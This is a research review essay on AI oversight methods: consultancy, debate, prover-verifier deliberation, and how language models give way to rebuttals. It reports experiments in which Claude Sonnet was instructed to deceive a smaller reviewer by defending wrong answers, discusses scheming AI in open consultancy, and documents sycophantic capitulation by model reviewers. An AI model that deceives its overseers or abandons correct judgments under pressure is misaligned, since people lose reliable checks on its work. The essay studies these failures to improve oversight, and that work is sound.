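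In the human consultancies of 2023, judges believed about 88% of right answers (*a*) and 40% of wrong ones (*b*). At those rates, judges facing an expert who was right 90% of the time would score 85%, less than the 90% they would get by always trusting the expert. They would do better than blind trust only if the expert were right less than about 83% of the time. (Real judges would presumably become more trusting if they knew how good the expert was.) Their judgments would still be useful, because 36% of the answers they rejected would be wrong, compared with 10% overall. A rejection would therefore be a good reason to recheck an answer, but not to reverse it.

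In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) argued for the open version, in which the AI chooses which answer to defend. Roger argued that this can work even if the AI may be scheming (pursuing hidden aims of its own), provided that developers train it to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. In this proposal, the AI picks an answer and defends it, an evaluator estimates how likely the answer is to be correct, and that estimate becomes the AI's reward. If correct answers are easier to defend convincingly, the training pushes the AI to choose them, whatever its aims. After training, users could simply trust its answers.

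The outcome depends on whether the truth is easier to defend when nobody argues back. Khan doubted this in a reply to Roger. He said he could write one plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and that a non-expert judge would accept either one if shown it alone. In a debate, the judge could compare the two.

Khan and colleagues' results give this objection some support, because selecting for persuasiveness helped the wrong side more. But their consultants didn't choose which answer to argue for, so the results don't show which one a consultant would learn to choose if it could. In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Roger pointed out that its results also don't show whether an AI trained to convince does best by arguing for what it believes, and that testing this would probably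 require fine-tuning models.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, criticised the assigned version for a different reason. It gives researchers as many wrong experts as right ones, which makes the two easy to compare but means that deferring to the expert scores badly. In practice, a person who checks an AI's work often knows that the AI is usually right and has good reason to defer. The assigned version can't show whether that knowledge makes people miss the errors the AI does make. Recchia and colleagues therefore told participants that the model was correct most of the time, and found even a simple form of open consultancy hard to beat reliably. They note that Sudhir and colleagues (2025) also criticised assigned consultancy as a benchmark, and proposed measuring how strongly a design rewards an expert for telling the truth instead of deceiving.

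That proposal suggests that studies could make the dispute less important by reporting *a* and *b* separately. Readers could then work out the accuracy for an expert of any quality. The 2023 and 2024 papers report overall accuracy as the main result and the split as a secondary one.

### Did the questions help?

Most of these comparisons are between one expert and two. They generally don't show whether the judge's questions help, because the judge can nearly always ask questions in consultancy.

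A consultant's replies can expose an error in an opening argument that sounded confident. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, the consultant claimed that a program first beat a professional Go player in 1996. The judge asked for the names of the program and the player, and for a source. The consultant named a program called Handtalk but gave no player or source, and loosened the date to "the 1990s". When the judge asked why it was avoiding the request, the consultant replied that records from those days were hard to find. From these vague replies, the judge correctly concluded that the claim was false. However, the judge and the consultant were both Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the judge may have known the answer already.

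The table lists the comparisons in these papers that bear on the effect of questions.

| Study | Design | Judges | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Debate | People | No questions, or the judge's own | Same accuracy |
| Khan and colleagues | Debate | Models | No questions, or a model's | Lower accuracy with questions |
| Khan and colleagues | Consultancy | People | A model's questions, or the judge's own | No significant difference |
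| Khan and colleagues | Consultancy | Models | From one round up to six | Higher accuracy with more rounds |
| Kenton and colleagues | Consultancy | Models | One round or three | No significant difference |

The two debate comparisons best isolate the effect of questions, because one group of judges asked none. Khan and colleagues were surprised that questions didn't help human judges, since a judge can use them to steer the experts towards whatever is still unclear. But in a debate, an opponent already challenges each expert, so the judge's questions may add less.

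In the third comparison, the version of consultancy that Khan and colleagues call "static" still contains questions. GPT-4-Turbo asked them beforehand, and the human judge read the finished exchange. The result therefore suggests that it matters little who asks the questions, but it doesn't show whether asking them helps.

The last two comparisons come closest to testing the effect of an author's replies. With one round, the judge decides straight after the opening argument, and each further round adds a question and a reply. Khan and colleagues found that extra rounds made model judges more accurate, but Kenton and colleagues, using different models and a wider range of questions, found no significant effect. Kenton and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the earlier one, but the two are consistent only for debate. Extra rounds also give the consultant more space to argue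 and quote, so even a clear gain in accuracy might not come from the questions.

Where accuracy did rise, it rose because both right and wrong consultants became less persuasive over the rounds, but the wrong ones more so. Khan and colleagues suspect that the growing number of questions in the transcript made the judge less sycophantic.

General scepticism is less useful when the author is usually right. Suppose, for illustration, that questioning lowers *a* by 5 points and *b* by 15. In assigned consultancy, accuracy rises by 5 points. With an author who is right 90% of the time, it falls by 3 points, because the judge wrongly rejects more additional right answers than it catches additional errors. Questioning could therefore look helpful in these experiments but do harm in a review of good work, unless a missed error is much worse than a false alarm.

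Less controlled evidence comes from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people could question a language model freely. They answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone, and credited strategies such as cross-examining the model. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants were significantly less likely to be right when they had gone beyond one turn of conversation. The same pattern appeared in a replication. This weakens the claim that cross-examination produced the gains, but it doesn't show that the extra turns misled participants, because people probably ask more about questions they find difficult. Recchia and colleagues suggest that a simpler strategy could explain some of the gains, in which participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

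Hearing a consultant helps people who can't see the source, as the rise from 60% to 78% shows. None of these studies establishes how much of that gain came from the replies and how much from the opening argument, because none required a group of human judges to decide from the opening argument alone. A few judges in the 2023 study stopped after one round, but by choice. A direct test would have one group of judges decide right after the opening argument and another group question the same consultant before deciding. The results would be reported separately for right and wrong consultants.

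## Do a verifier's challenges separate right answers from wrong ones?

The judges in the consultancy studies had to choose between two answers. A reviewer can also question an author with the more modest aim of deciding which answers to rely on and which to set aside for more work.

In *LM vs LM*, an early version for language models, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) imitated cross-examination in court by having one model question another about a factual claim and look for contradictions. In their example, a model claimed that Hera was the Greek god of marriage. When the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage was, the model answered Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim. Across several sets of factual questions, examiners caught more than 70% of the false claims, and more than 80% of the claims they rejected were false.

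In *Trust but Verify* (May 2026), Sedoc, Zhang and Foster tested a more structured exchange, which they call prover-verifier deliberation. The prover is the author and the verifier is the reviewer.

### How the exchange works

The author answers a multiple-choice question and sends the reviewer a one-sentence case, three to five subclaims that the reviewer can check separately, and a short paragraph of reasoning. The reviewer accepts the answer if the argument holds up and rejects it if it finds a flaw. Otherwise, it asks a question about the most doubtful subclaim. The author defends that subclaim, or changes its answer if it finds a mistake, and the reviewer decides again. If the reviewer is still asking questions on its twelfth turn, the exchange counts as a rejection.

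The system treats an answer as reliable only if the reviewer accepts it and the author never changed it. It withholds the rest for a stronger model or a person to check. The idea is that the argument for a wrong answer usually has a weak step, and an author who has to defend that step will contradict itself or back down. Sedoc and colleagues withhold changed answers because they take a change as a sign that the author was unsure. In a second paper, *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), they give another reason, that a changed answer is a new claim and needs its own review.

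A stubborn author meets half of this condition automatically. The prompt gives the author two conflicting instructions: never to contradict its earlier statements, and to correct any error openly.

The design comes from interactive proofs in computer science, which have mathematical guarantees against accepting false claims. Those guarantees don't apply to a reviewer that can miss errors and reject sound arguments, so evidence for this method has to come from experiments.

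### An example

Sedoc and colleagues print one full exchange between two Anthropic models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the author and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the reviewer. The question is how to design a kit that quickly detects a retrovirus during an outbreak. Sonnet chose option D, which was to identify the virus by sequencing cDNA (a DNA copy of the virus's RNA) and then develop a real-time PCR kit.

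One of Sonnet's five subclaims was that a laboratory must copy the RNA into cDNA before sequencing it. Haiku objected that modern machines can sequence RNA directly, and asked whether "real-time PCR" clearly included the copying step. Sonnet replied that direct RNA sequencing exists but isn't the standard, validated method for designing diagnostic kits, and that virologists understand "real-time PCR" to include the copying step when the target is RNA. Haiku accepted this reply, and answer D was correct.

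Haiku's objection was sound, and Sonnet replaced its claim that copying is necessary with a weaker claim about standard practice. The exchange still counts as "accepted without revision", because only a change in the chosen option counts as a revision. Sonnet gave no source for the weaker claim, and Haiku accepted it as plausible, much as a code reviewer might accept that something is "4 lines above" without looking.

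### Results on graduate-level science questions

The main test used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard for non-experts even with web access. The table uses the counts Zhang and colleagues published in September. "Accepted" means accepted without a change of answer.

| Author | Reviewer | Right first answers accepted | Wrong first answers accepted | First answers that were right | Accepted answers that were right |
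|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 (67%) | 7 of 47 (15%) | 76.3% | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 (54%) | 2 of 45 (4%) | 77.3% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 109 of 190 (57%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 96.0% | 97.3% |

The first two reviewers separated right answers from wrong ones well. About one in four of Sonnet's first answers was wrong, compared with about one in fifteen of those that Haiku accepted. But Haiku also rejected a third of the right answers.

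Gemini's 97.3% is a similar result, but 96% of its answers were right before review. Flash-Lite withheld 81 right answers and 5 wrong ones. There were only 8 wrong answers in total, so this pair gives little evidence of how well Flash-Lite spots errors.

Sedoc and colleagues argue that a reviewer can catch faulty reasoning without knowing the subject, by asking how one step follows from another. They point to chemistry, where every answer that GPT-5.4-mini accepted was right. But it accepted only about 15 of the 93 answers, and more than half of the 78 it withheld were also right. Extreme caution therefore explains the result about as well as skill at finding faulty reasoning does.

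### Two sets of figures for Sonnet and Haiku

The figures for the Sonnet and Haiku pair differ between the May paper's main results table and the September paper. In the May table, Haiku accepted 77% of the answers, and 84.2% of those were right. In the September paper, it accepted 55%, and 93.5% of those were right. The figures for the other two pairs match.

The September figures also appear in an appendix to the May paper, which reports a separate set of runs it calls "clean". The conflict is therefore within the May paper, between its two sets of runs. Neither paper explains what made one set clean or why the results differ.

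Converted from percentages to counts, the main table shows that Haiku accepted 152 answers (128 right, 24 wrong). In the clean runs, it accepted 108 (101 right, 7 wrong). In both sets, about half of the withheld answers were right. So Haiku was simply much readier to accept answers in the first set. The difference of 44 answers is too large to be due to chance, so something in the set-up must have changed.

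The clean runs are probably the better guide, because the researchers chose them for the later paper and published the counts. Still, one version of what was supposedly the same test let through more than three times as many wrong answers as the other. Anyone who uses this method would need to measure the error rate of their own set-up.

### Comparison with other methods at their cost

Sedoc and colleagues compared deliberation with other ways of deciding which of Sonnet's answers to rely on. They counted the model calls each method used per question.

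In self-consistency, Sonnet answers the same question eight times, and the system relies on the answer if all eight agree. In their version of debate, three copies of Sonnet read each other's answers and revise their own over two rounds, and the system relies on the answer if all three agree at the end. Unlike the debates described earlier, this one has no judge, and no copy has to argue the other side. In the single-call version, Sonnet writes both the author's and the reviewer's parts in one response.

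| Method | Calls per question | Marked reliable (main table) | Of those, right | Marked reliable (clean runs) | Of those, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 1 | 63% | 83.9% | 60% | 83.1% |
| Deliberation | about 3 | 77% | 84.2% | 55% | 93.5% |
| Deliberation with a required challenge | about 6 | 65% | 89.9% | 51% | 91.1% |
| Self-consistency | 8 | 72% | 91.5% | | |
| Debate | 9 | 95% | 85.7% | 95% | 85.7% |

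(The call counts come from the main table. The appendix also lists self-consistency, but with Sonnet in a mode that reasons at greater length, so that figure isn't comparable.)

Sedoc and colleagues conclude that deliberation matches self-consistency with a fraction of the compute, but the main table supports this only loosely. The three-call version was 7 points less accurate than self-consistency, and the six-call version came close but marked fewer answers as reliable. In the clean runs, the three-call version was slightly more accurate than self-consistency was in the main table, but it covered 55% of questions instead of 72%.

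Debate barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The three copies agreed on all but nine questions, so the system relied on nearly every answer, including 27 wrong ones.

The single-call version tests whether the reviewer needs to be separate. When Sonnet was free to accept its own argument at once, it always did, so the researchers required it to raise at least one challenge. With that rule, its accepted answers were about as accurate as those in the main table's deliberation runs, though it accepted fewer. In the clean runs, the separate reviewer was about 10 points better. The appendix also lists a "self-play" run, apparently with Sonnet in both roles but in separate calls. The reviewer accepted 63% of answers, and 94.4% of those were right, at least as good as the result with Haiku. If that was the setup, separating the roles matters more than using a different model.

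Deliberation and self-consistency catch partly different errors. Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all eight times on 12 questions, and deliberation with a required challenge withheld 8 of those answers. Deliberation accepted 13 wrong answers, but Sonnet's eight attempts disagreed on 9 of those questions. When both methods approved an answer, it was right 96.3% of the time, but they both approved an answer on only 54% of questions, and using both takes about 14 calls.

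Giving the author more attempts led to more wrong answers being accepted. In one version, an author whose answer had failed could try again with a summary of its earlier failures. In the clean runs, this raised the number of accepted right answers from 101 to 140 and accepted wrong answers from 7 to 18. A code author who can resubmit until a reviewer is satisfied has the same advantage.

### Authors told to defend a wrong answer

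In these tests, the author defended the answer it thought was right. Zhang and colleagues also tried a dishonest author. They gave Sonnet the correct answer to each of the 198 questions and told it to defend a wrong one. In one version, Sonnet picked a plausible wrong option and argued for it. In the other, they also told Sonnet that the reviewer was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence. Haiku reviewed as usual, without knowing about these instructions.

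Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers in the first version (6.1%) and 18 in the second (9.1%). This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). Four exchanges counted as rejections only because Sonnet's output was malformed, but this barely affects the rates.

Haiku accepted honest mistakes more often, in 7 of 47 cases (15%). The difference may be noise with so few cases, but it could plausibly be because Sonnet made its honest mistakes on questions hard enough to fool it. The deception test covered all 198 questions, including easy ones where Haiku may have known the answer. Kenton and colleagues gave the same explanation for a similar pattern in their consultancies.

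The results are encouraging, but they cover only two prompts. Nobody trained Sonnet to deceive Haiku or picked out its most persuasive arguments, as Khan and colleagues did for their consultants. Zhang and colleagues say that the rates aren't an upper limit on what a more capable deceiver could achieve.

### Failure on harder questions

The same pair failed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. On 513 multiple-choice questions, Haiku accepted 134 of Sonnet's 417 wrong first answers (32.1%) and 24 of its 96 right ones (25.0%). Only 15% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 19% of Sonnet's first answers overall. The answers it withheld were right slightly more often than those it accepted, although the difference is just within the range of chance.

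Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged what it partly understood and accepted what it couldn't evaluate. That would explain the result, but they didn't test this explanation, and in September Zhang and colleagues presented it only as one possibility.

A stronger pair, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the author and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the reviewer, did better. The reviewer accepted 158 of 215 right first answers (73.5%) and 110 of 298 wrong ones (36.9%). Of the answers it accepted, 59% were right, compared with 42% of all first answers. This sorting is useful, but about two in five accepted answers were still wrong.

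The results also differed widely by subject. In mathematics, 77% of accepted answers were right, compared with 28% of withheld ones. In engineering, withheld answers were right more often (56%) than accepted ones (31%), though there were only 25 questions. This may be because mathematical arguments are easier to check step by step.

The May paper also reports a small positive result for a third pair, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, whose accepted answers were 4.3 points more accurate than the rest. This figure is best ignored because, according to the September paper, nobody can calculate it from that pair's records, which don't show whether the author changed its answers.

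The failure on Humanity's Last Exam shows up only when someone compares the accuracy of accepted and withheld answers, which requires knowing which ones are correct. Sedoc and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a built-in warning that shows, without the correct answers, when questions are too hard for the reviewer. To a user without those answers, Haiku's acceptances on the hard questions look like its acceptances on the easier ones. The user could get a warning by first testing the pair on similar questions with known answers.

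### What an interviewer learns from follow-up questions

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, used questioning to assess the model that gives the answers, rather than asking for a verdict on each answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o interviewed six models, including another copy of itself. It reworded questions from existing tests so that the models couldn't rely on memorised answers. When it found an error, it gave a hint without revealing the solution, then asked follow-up questions such as "How did you determine Jasmine's rate of water consumption per mile?"

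The hints changed the ranking of the models. On mathematics problems, the specialised model Qwen2.5-Math first got 30% right and the general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B got 25%. After two rounds of feedback, Llama had 55% and Qwen 48%. A single test would have ranked Qwen higher and not shown that Llama was better at using criticism. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, though, because the interviewer gave feedback only when it found an error. No comparison group had a second try without a hint, so the effect of the hints can't be separated from the effect of trying again.

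On the mathematics problems, models also supported their answers better under follow-up questions when those answers were right. GPT-4o handled 99% of follow-ups well when it had solved the original problem, but only 17% when it had failed. For the older GPT-3.5, the figures were 90% and 56%.

A good reply therefore gives a reviewer stronger evidence of a right answer from some authors than from others. On these figures, a good reply from GPT-4o was almost six times as likely after a right answer as after a wrong one, while one from GPT-3.5 was only 1.6 times as likely. The strength of that evidence also depends on the subject. On a second set of reasoning problems, GPT-4o handled 96% of follow-ups well after a right answer and 82% after a wrong one, so a good reply there was only weak evidence that the answer was right.

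These ratios may be too high. The interviewer had already assessed the first answer when it graded the follow-up, so a negative first assessment could have lowered the second grade. Its assessments were only about 90% accurate. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the specific numbers are mostly of historical interest.

Longer conversations may also make the interviewer less likely to favor long answers. Longer answers tended to score higher in an ordinary single test of factual knowledge (a correlation of 0.37), but this link weakened as the interview went on.

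### What the replies contributed

None of these studies measures how accurately the reviewer judges answers both before and after reading the reply. As in consultancy, the opening argument alone might have been enough to produce their results.

Haiku often decided from the opening argument alone. In the May paper's main table, it took an average of 1.7 turns per question. Any exchange with a reply takes at least two turns, so at least roughly 30% of the exchanges must have ended at the first verdict, before Sonnet had replied. The system treats an answer that Haiku accepted at once the same as one that survived questioning. Neither paper reports how many of the questions Haiku can answer without help, so some of its success may come from knowing the answer.

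The version with a required challenge comes closest to testing the effect of the replies, because the reviewer can't accept an answer without reading at least one reply. In the main table, wrong answers accepted fell from 24 to 13 with this requirement, and right ones fell from 128 to 116. In the clean runs, however, wrong answers accepted rose from 7 to 9, while right ones fell from 101 to 92. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the replies, because the prompt for this version also told the reviewer to be stricter. Cohen and colleagues' test of cross-examination without follow-up questions doesn't isolate it either, because the examiner still read the answers to its first questions.

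Questioning can also improve the author's answer without improving the reviewer's judgment. We can calculate this effect by comparing the September paper's counts of right first answers with the final accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, Sonnet went from 151 right answers to 147, GPT-5.4 from 153 to 154, and Gemini from 190 to 187. On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonnet went from 96 to 103 and GPT-5.5 from 215 to 234. Accuracy barely changed on the easier set and rose a little on the harder one, where there were more mistakes to correct. Asking the author to try again might have had the same effect.

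Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown whether dialogue is better than giving the reviewer the same evidence in writing. They propose a study in which some people would receive a fixed file of evidence and others would request items from the same file as they went along.

The direct test suggested earlier for human judges would be simpler with language models, because the same reviewer could be run in two fresh sessions. One session could read only the saved opening argument, and the other could read the whole saved exchange. Separate sessions matter because a reviewer that had already given a verdict might stick to it whatever the reply contained.

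## Why do language models give way to a reply?

A reviewer that has already given a verdict may cling to it or abandon it too easily. When someone disputes a language model's answer, the model often changes it, even when the answer was right. There are at least four possible explanations. The model may defer to whoever is speaking to it. It may anchor on the first account it reads. A detailed argument may convince it even though one step is wrong. Or a long conversation may distract it from the artifact.

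The right remedy depends on why the model gives way. Hiding who wrote a reply should reduce deference, but the model could still be persuaded by a mistaken argument. An experimenter could separate the causes by changing one feature of the exchange at a time.

| Explanation | What to change | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to the speaker | Present the same reply as the author's message or as a stranger's text | The reviewer gives way more to the author's message |
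| Anchoring | Show the reply before or after the reviewer examines the artifact | The reviewer leans towards whichever account it read first |
| Detailed but wrong reasoning | Give the whole argument or only its conclusion | The reviewer gives way more to the whole argument, even when it is wrong |
| Distraction | Add unrelated conversation | The reviewer makes more mistakes although the reply is the same |

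The experimenter would also need to know which of the reviewer's objections were right. Nobody appears to have run all four comparisons with a reviewer and an author, but several experiments cover part of the table.

### The same disagreement presented in two ways

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) starts from the puzzle that language models readily agree with users who contradict them, yet researchers rely on these models to judge which of two conflicting answers is better.

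Kim and Khashabi had eight models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta answer multiple-choice questions on common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects, and explain their reasoning. They then paired each answer with a conflicting one from another model, the challenger. If the first answer was wrong, they chose a challenger that had answered correctly. About half of the first answers were right, so about half of the challenges were mistaken. Nobody had told the challengers to deceive, so their arguments resembled an honest author's defence.

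In one condition, the first model received the challenger's full reasoning as the user's next message. In the other, it saw the question and both answers side by side and had to decide which was correct. The model and the two arguments were the same in both conditions, so any difference in which answer it chose has to come from the presentation.

Other versions of the rebuttal varied the amount of reasoning and the tone. The table gives averages over the eight models. (The side-by-side averages are calculated from the figures for each model.)

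| How the model met the other answer | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% | 25 |
| Rebuttal with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 21 |
| Rebuttal with half the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% | 18 |
| Bare answer, neutral wording | 16.4% | 31.7% | 15 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 22 |
| Casual remark on the point of disagreement | 38.1% | 58.8% | 21 |
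| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 17 |

Seven of the eight models gave way to the full rebuttal more often in conversation than in the side-by-side comparison. Llama 3.3 70B abandoned 80% of its right answers in conversation, compared with 43% side by side. GPT-4.1 abandoned far fewer, but its rate also rose, from 13% side by side to 24% in conversation. Only GPT-4o mini abandoned fewer right answers in conversation.

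Models also accepted more valid corrections in conversation, so the gap between the two rates narrowed by less than 4 points. This gap measures how well a model tells good challenges from bad ones. Across all seven presentations it stayed between 15 and 25 points, while the overall share of answers that models changed ranged from 24% to 85%. The presentation therefore affected how readily models changed their answers much more than how well they chose when to change them.

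### Deference or detailed reasoning?

The side-by-side comparison doesn't prove that deference was the cause. Besides hiding who had made each argument, it hid that one of the answers was the model's own. The model was also instructed to analyse both arguments before answering in the side-by-side version, but to reply with only a letter in the full-rebuttal version. Some of the side-by-side version's advantage may therefore come from reasoning before answering.

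The two rebuttals that gave only an answer, without reasons, are better evidence of deference. Models abandoned 16% of their right answers when the wording was neutral, but 76% when the rebuttal was the casual "The answer should be C". However, the neutral version also included a reminder to consider the earlier analysis, and the casual one sounds as if it came from someone who knows the answer. People who speak so flatly are often right, so giving way is sometimes reasonable. In a review, though, the author's confidence is a poor guide, because most authors believe their work is right.

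The reasoning in a reply also had its own effect. With neutral wording throughout, models abandoned 16% of their right answers when the reply gave only an answer, 34% when it included half the argument, and 45% when it included all of it. These arguments were wrong, so detail alone can mislead. But more detail also led models to correct more of their wrong answers, and the gap between the two rates grew.

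At least some of this persuasion was deserved. Kim and Khashabi had another model grade both arguments in 319 of the disagreements on a 25-point scale. On average, successful rebuttals scored 0.9 points higher than the arguments they replaced, and unsuccessful ones scored 2.6 points lower than the arguments they failed to replace. The scores varied widely within both groups, so plenty of weaker arguments probably won.

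How often models gave way also depended on the subject. Averaged over the different rebuttals, they abandoned 57% of their right answers on common-sense questions and 31% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. If review works the same way, an author could more easily talk a model out of an objection about whether code suits its purpose than one about arithmetic.

### What happens when the challenges continue?

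An author who fails to convince a reviewer can try again. In *TRUTH DECAY*, Liu, Akalin and colleagues (2025) challenged a language model's answer to each multiple-choice question one, three or seven times. Some challenges were stock phrases that expressed doubt, claimed that others disagreed or stated an answer as fact. Other challenges argued for a wrong answer with reasons that a separate model had written to be as believable as possible.

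When the challenges were the stock phrases criticising its answers, Claude Haiku's accuracy fell from 77% after the first challenge to 30% after the seventh. Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 29% to 5% on questions with ten options, where guessing would have scored about 10%. Such low scores are partly due to the script, which challenged right and wrong answers alike, so a model that kept switching would eventually abandon a right answer.

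Even a fairly steady model can lose many right answers over repeated challenges. On one set of questions, Claude Haiku changed about 10% of its initially right answers at each challenge. If every challenge removed a tenth of the remaining right answers, only 48% would be left after seven. Haiku changed initially wrong answers much more often, up to half of the time, but this rate also counts changes from one wrong option to another, so it doesn't measure how often the model corrected itself.

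In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) separated changes towards the truth from changes away from it. They challenged the answers of ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to mathematics and medical questions. The models changed a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7%.

The apparent net gain partly reflects how often the models were wrong to begin with, because both percentages are shares of all cases and only a wrong answer can move towards the truth. Kim and Khashabi avoid this problem by dividing the number of changes in each direction by the number of answers that could have changed that way. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy under rebuttal only by changes from right to wrong, because accepting a valid correction is not clearly an error.

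Simple rebuttals produced the most changes towards the truth, and rebuttals with citations produced the most changes away from it. A wrong reply with a reference attached may therefore be especially dangerous in review. Once a model gave way, the sycophantic behaviour persisted 78.5% of the time.

In *SycEval*, models gave way more often when the rebuttal was presented outside the conversation than when it followed their own answer, which doesn't fit the idea that conversation itself makes models yield. Perhaps seeing their earlier answer anchors models to it a little. If so, anchoring protects a reviewer that forms its own view before hearing from the author, but harms one that hears from the author first.

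### Model reviewers facing authors

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, came closest to testing how a reviewer responds to an author. They took 100 papers from ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference: 25 rejected papers and 25 from each of the three levels of acceptance. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 reviewed each paper and scored it from 0 to 10. Each model then read a rebuttal that confidently disputed its criticisms but offered no new evidence.

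Scores rose by an average of 0.42 points with Gemini and 0.65 with GPT, and none fell. The share of scores that rose is 81% in the text but 89% in a figure caption. Either figure would be far above the rate among human reviewers at ICLR in 2024 and 2025. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for research, 17% to 23% of their scores rose after the authors' rebuttals, about 1% fell, and the rest stayed the same. Those reviewers were reading real rebuttals, some of which presumably did contain new evidence.

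Wang and colleagues describe the models' behaviour as near-universal capitulation. That seems broadly right, because scores rose as much for rejected papers as for the best ones. But they don't report any test in which the models rescored a paper without seeing a rebuttal, so part of the rise could come from being asked to score the paper again. They also didn't establish which criticisms were correct, so some of the higher scores may have been more accurate than the originals.

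For comparison, *LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated a process in which authors revised their papers between reviews. The average score for human-written papers rose by 0.36 points, from 5.66 to 6.02. The comparison is rough because the models and papers were different, but it is worrying that a rebuttal with no evidence raised scores at least as much as an actual revision.

None of these experiments measured how often a model reviewer withdrew a correct criticism, and there appears to be no such measurement for code review either. The closest figure comes from Kim and Khashabi's experiment, in which models abandoned 45% of their correct answers after a full rebuttal. Those were answers to multiple-choice questions, and the models had no artifact to check.

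### Confidence and authority before the verdict

Pressure doesn't always make a model reviewer lenient. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, an August 2026 preprint, Furtmann and Gerard wrote ten descriptions of clinical research methods with one major flaw each, and ten matching versions without the flaw. They submitted these to models from OpenAI and Anthropic 4,200 times, varying the user's stated expertise and the wording of the request. Some requests expressed confidence in the methods or appealed to authority.

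The models endorsed a flawed description in only 3 of 2,100 cases. Their usual mistake was to recommend major revision of a sound one. Anthropic's models did this 14.5% of the time and OpenAI's did it 48.8% of the time. These false alarms were more common with confident or authoritative wording, though the overall effect of wording was not significant.

A reviewer that criticises everything would never endorse a flawed description, so OpenAI's low rate of endorsing them is less impressive than it looks. Anthropic's models passed about 85% of the sound descriptions and endorsed none of the flawed ones in 1,050 attempts. But a model can recommend revision without finding the actual flaw, and there were only ten flawed descriptions.

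The user in this experiment spoke only before the verdict, so the models had no objection to withdraw, and the flaw was in the text they were given. A reviewer could resist this kind of pressure and still give way once an author answered its specific criticism. It could also raise a paper's score by half a point, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, and still recommend a major revision.

### Stubbornness and the self-correction blind spot

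Models can also fail to change an answer when they should, perhaps because they don't know the right answer or because they never recheck the one they gave. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these causes by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. In the simplest example, the user's message stated that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model explained that the answer was 2. The model ended its turn without correcting the same statement when it was in its own reply.

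Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy falls when the error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user made the error and 20% when the error is its own has a blind spot of 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering, and it was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or did slightly better with their own errors.

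Training seems to be a large part of the cause. Most example conversations used to train ordinary models contain no self-correction, while those for reasoning models contain a great deal. Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included self-correction, and its blind spot shrank by 76%.

The effect is much smaller for errors that models make naturally. When Tsui presented models with their own earlier mistakes as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have known enough to catch more, but the result suggests that a fresh session of the same model will still miss most of these mistakes. Song proposed the blind spot as a reason why reviews in a fresh session work better, but did not measure it. A gain of this size would be consistent with the small lead that fresh sessions kept after Song's correction.

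A model's earlier words can also mislead it on a new request. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user asking a model to switch to a different plotting method. When the model could see its earlier code, it carried over a setting from the old method, which caused a bug. It wrote a correct program without the earlier code.

Deference alone does not easily explain Tsui's finding that models contradicted the user more readily than themselves, possibly because nobody had challenged the model's own error. A model seldom rechecks its answer unprompted, but it often gives way when a user disputes it. A model reviewer could therefore keep its false alarms until the author objects, and then withdraw correct findings along with them.

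### Do these results hold for newer models?

Most of these figures come from models released in 2024 and 2025. Kim and Khashabi's comparison appears not to have been repeated on models from 2026, and *TRUTH DECAY* used only small models from 2024. The blind spot is probably less of a problem now for reviewers that reason before answering. However, more capable models don't necessarily hold firm, since GPT 5.1 raised its scores more than Gemini 2.5 did in response to empty rebuttals.

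*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, while Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus scored moderate to high. But the test measured how much models validated people who described conflicts at home or at work. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identify five main ways researchers measure sycophancy, and a model that does well on one may not do well on another. A low sycophancy score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model will defend a correct objection as a reviewer.

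### Which remedies work?

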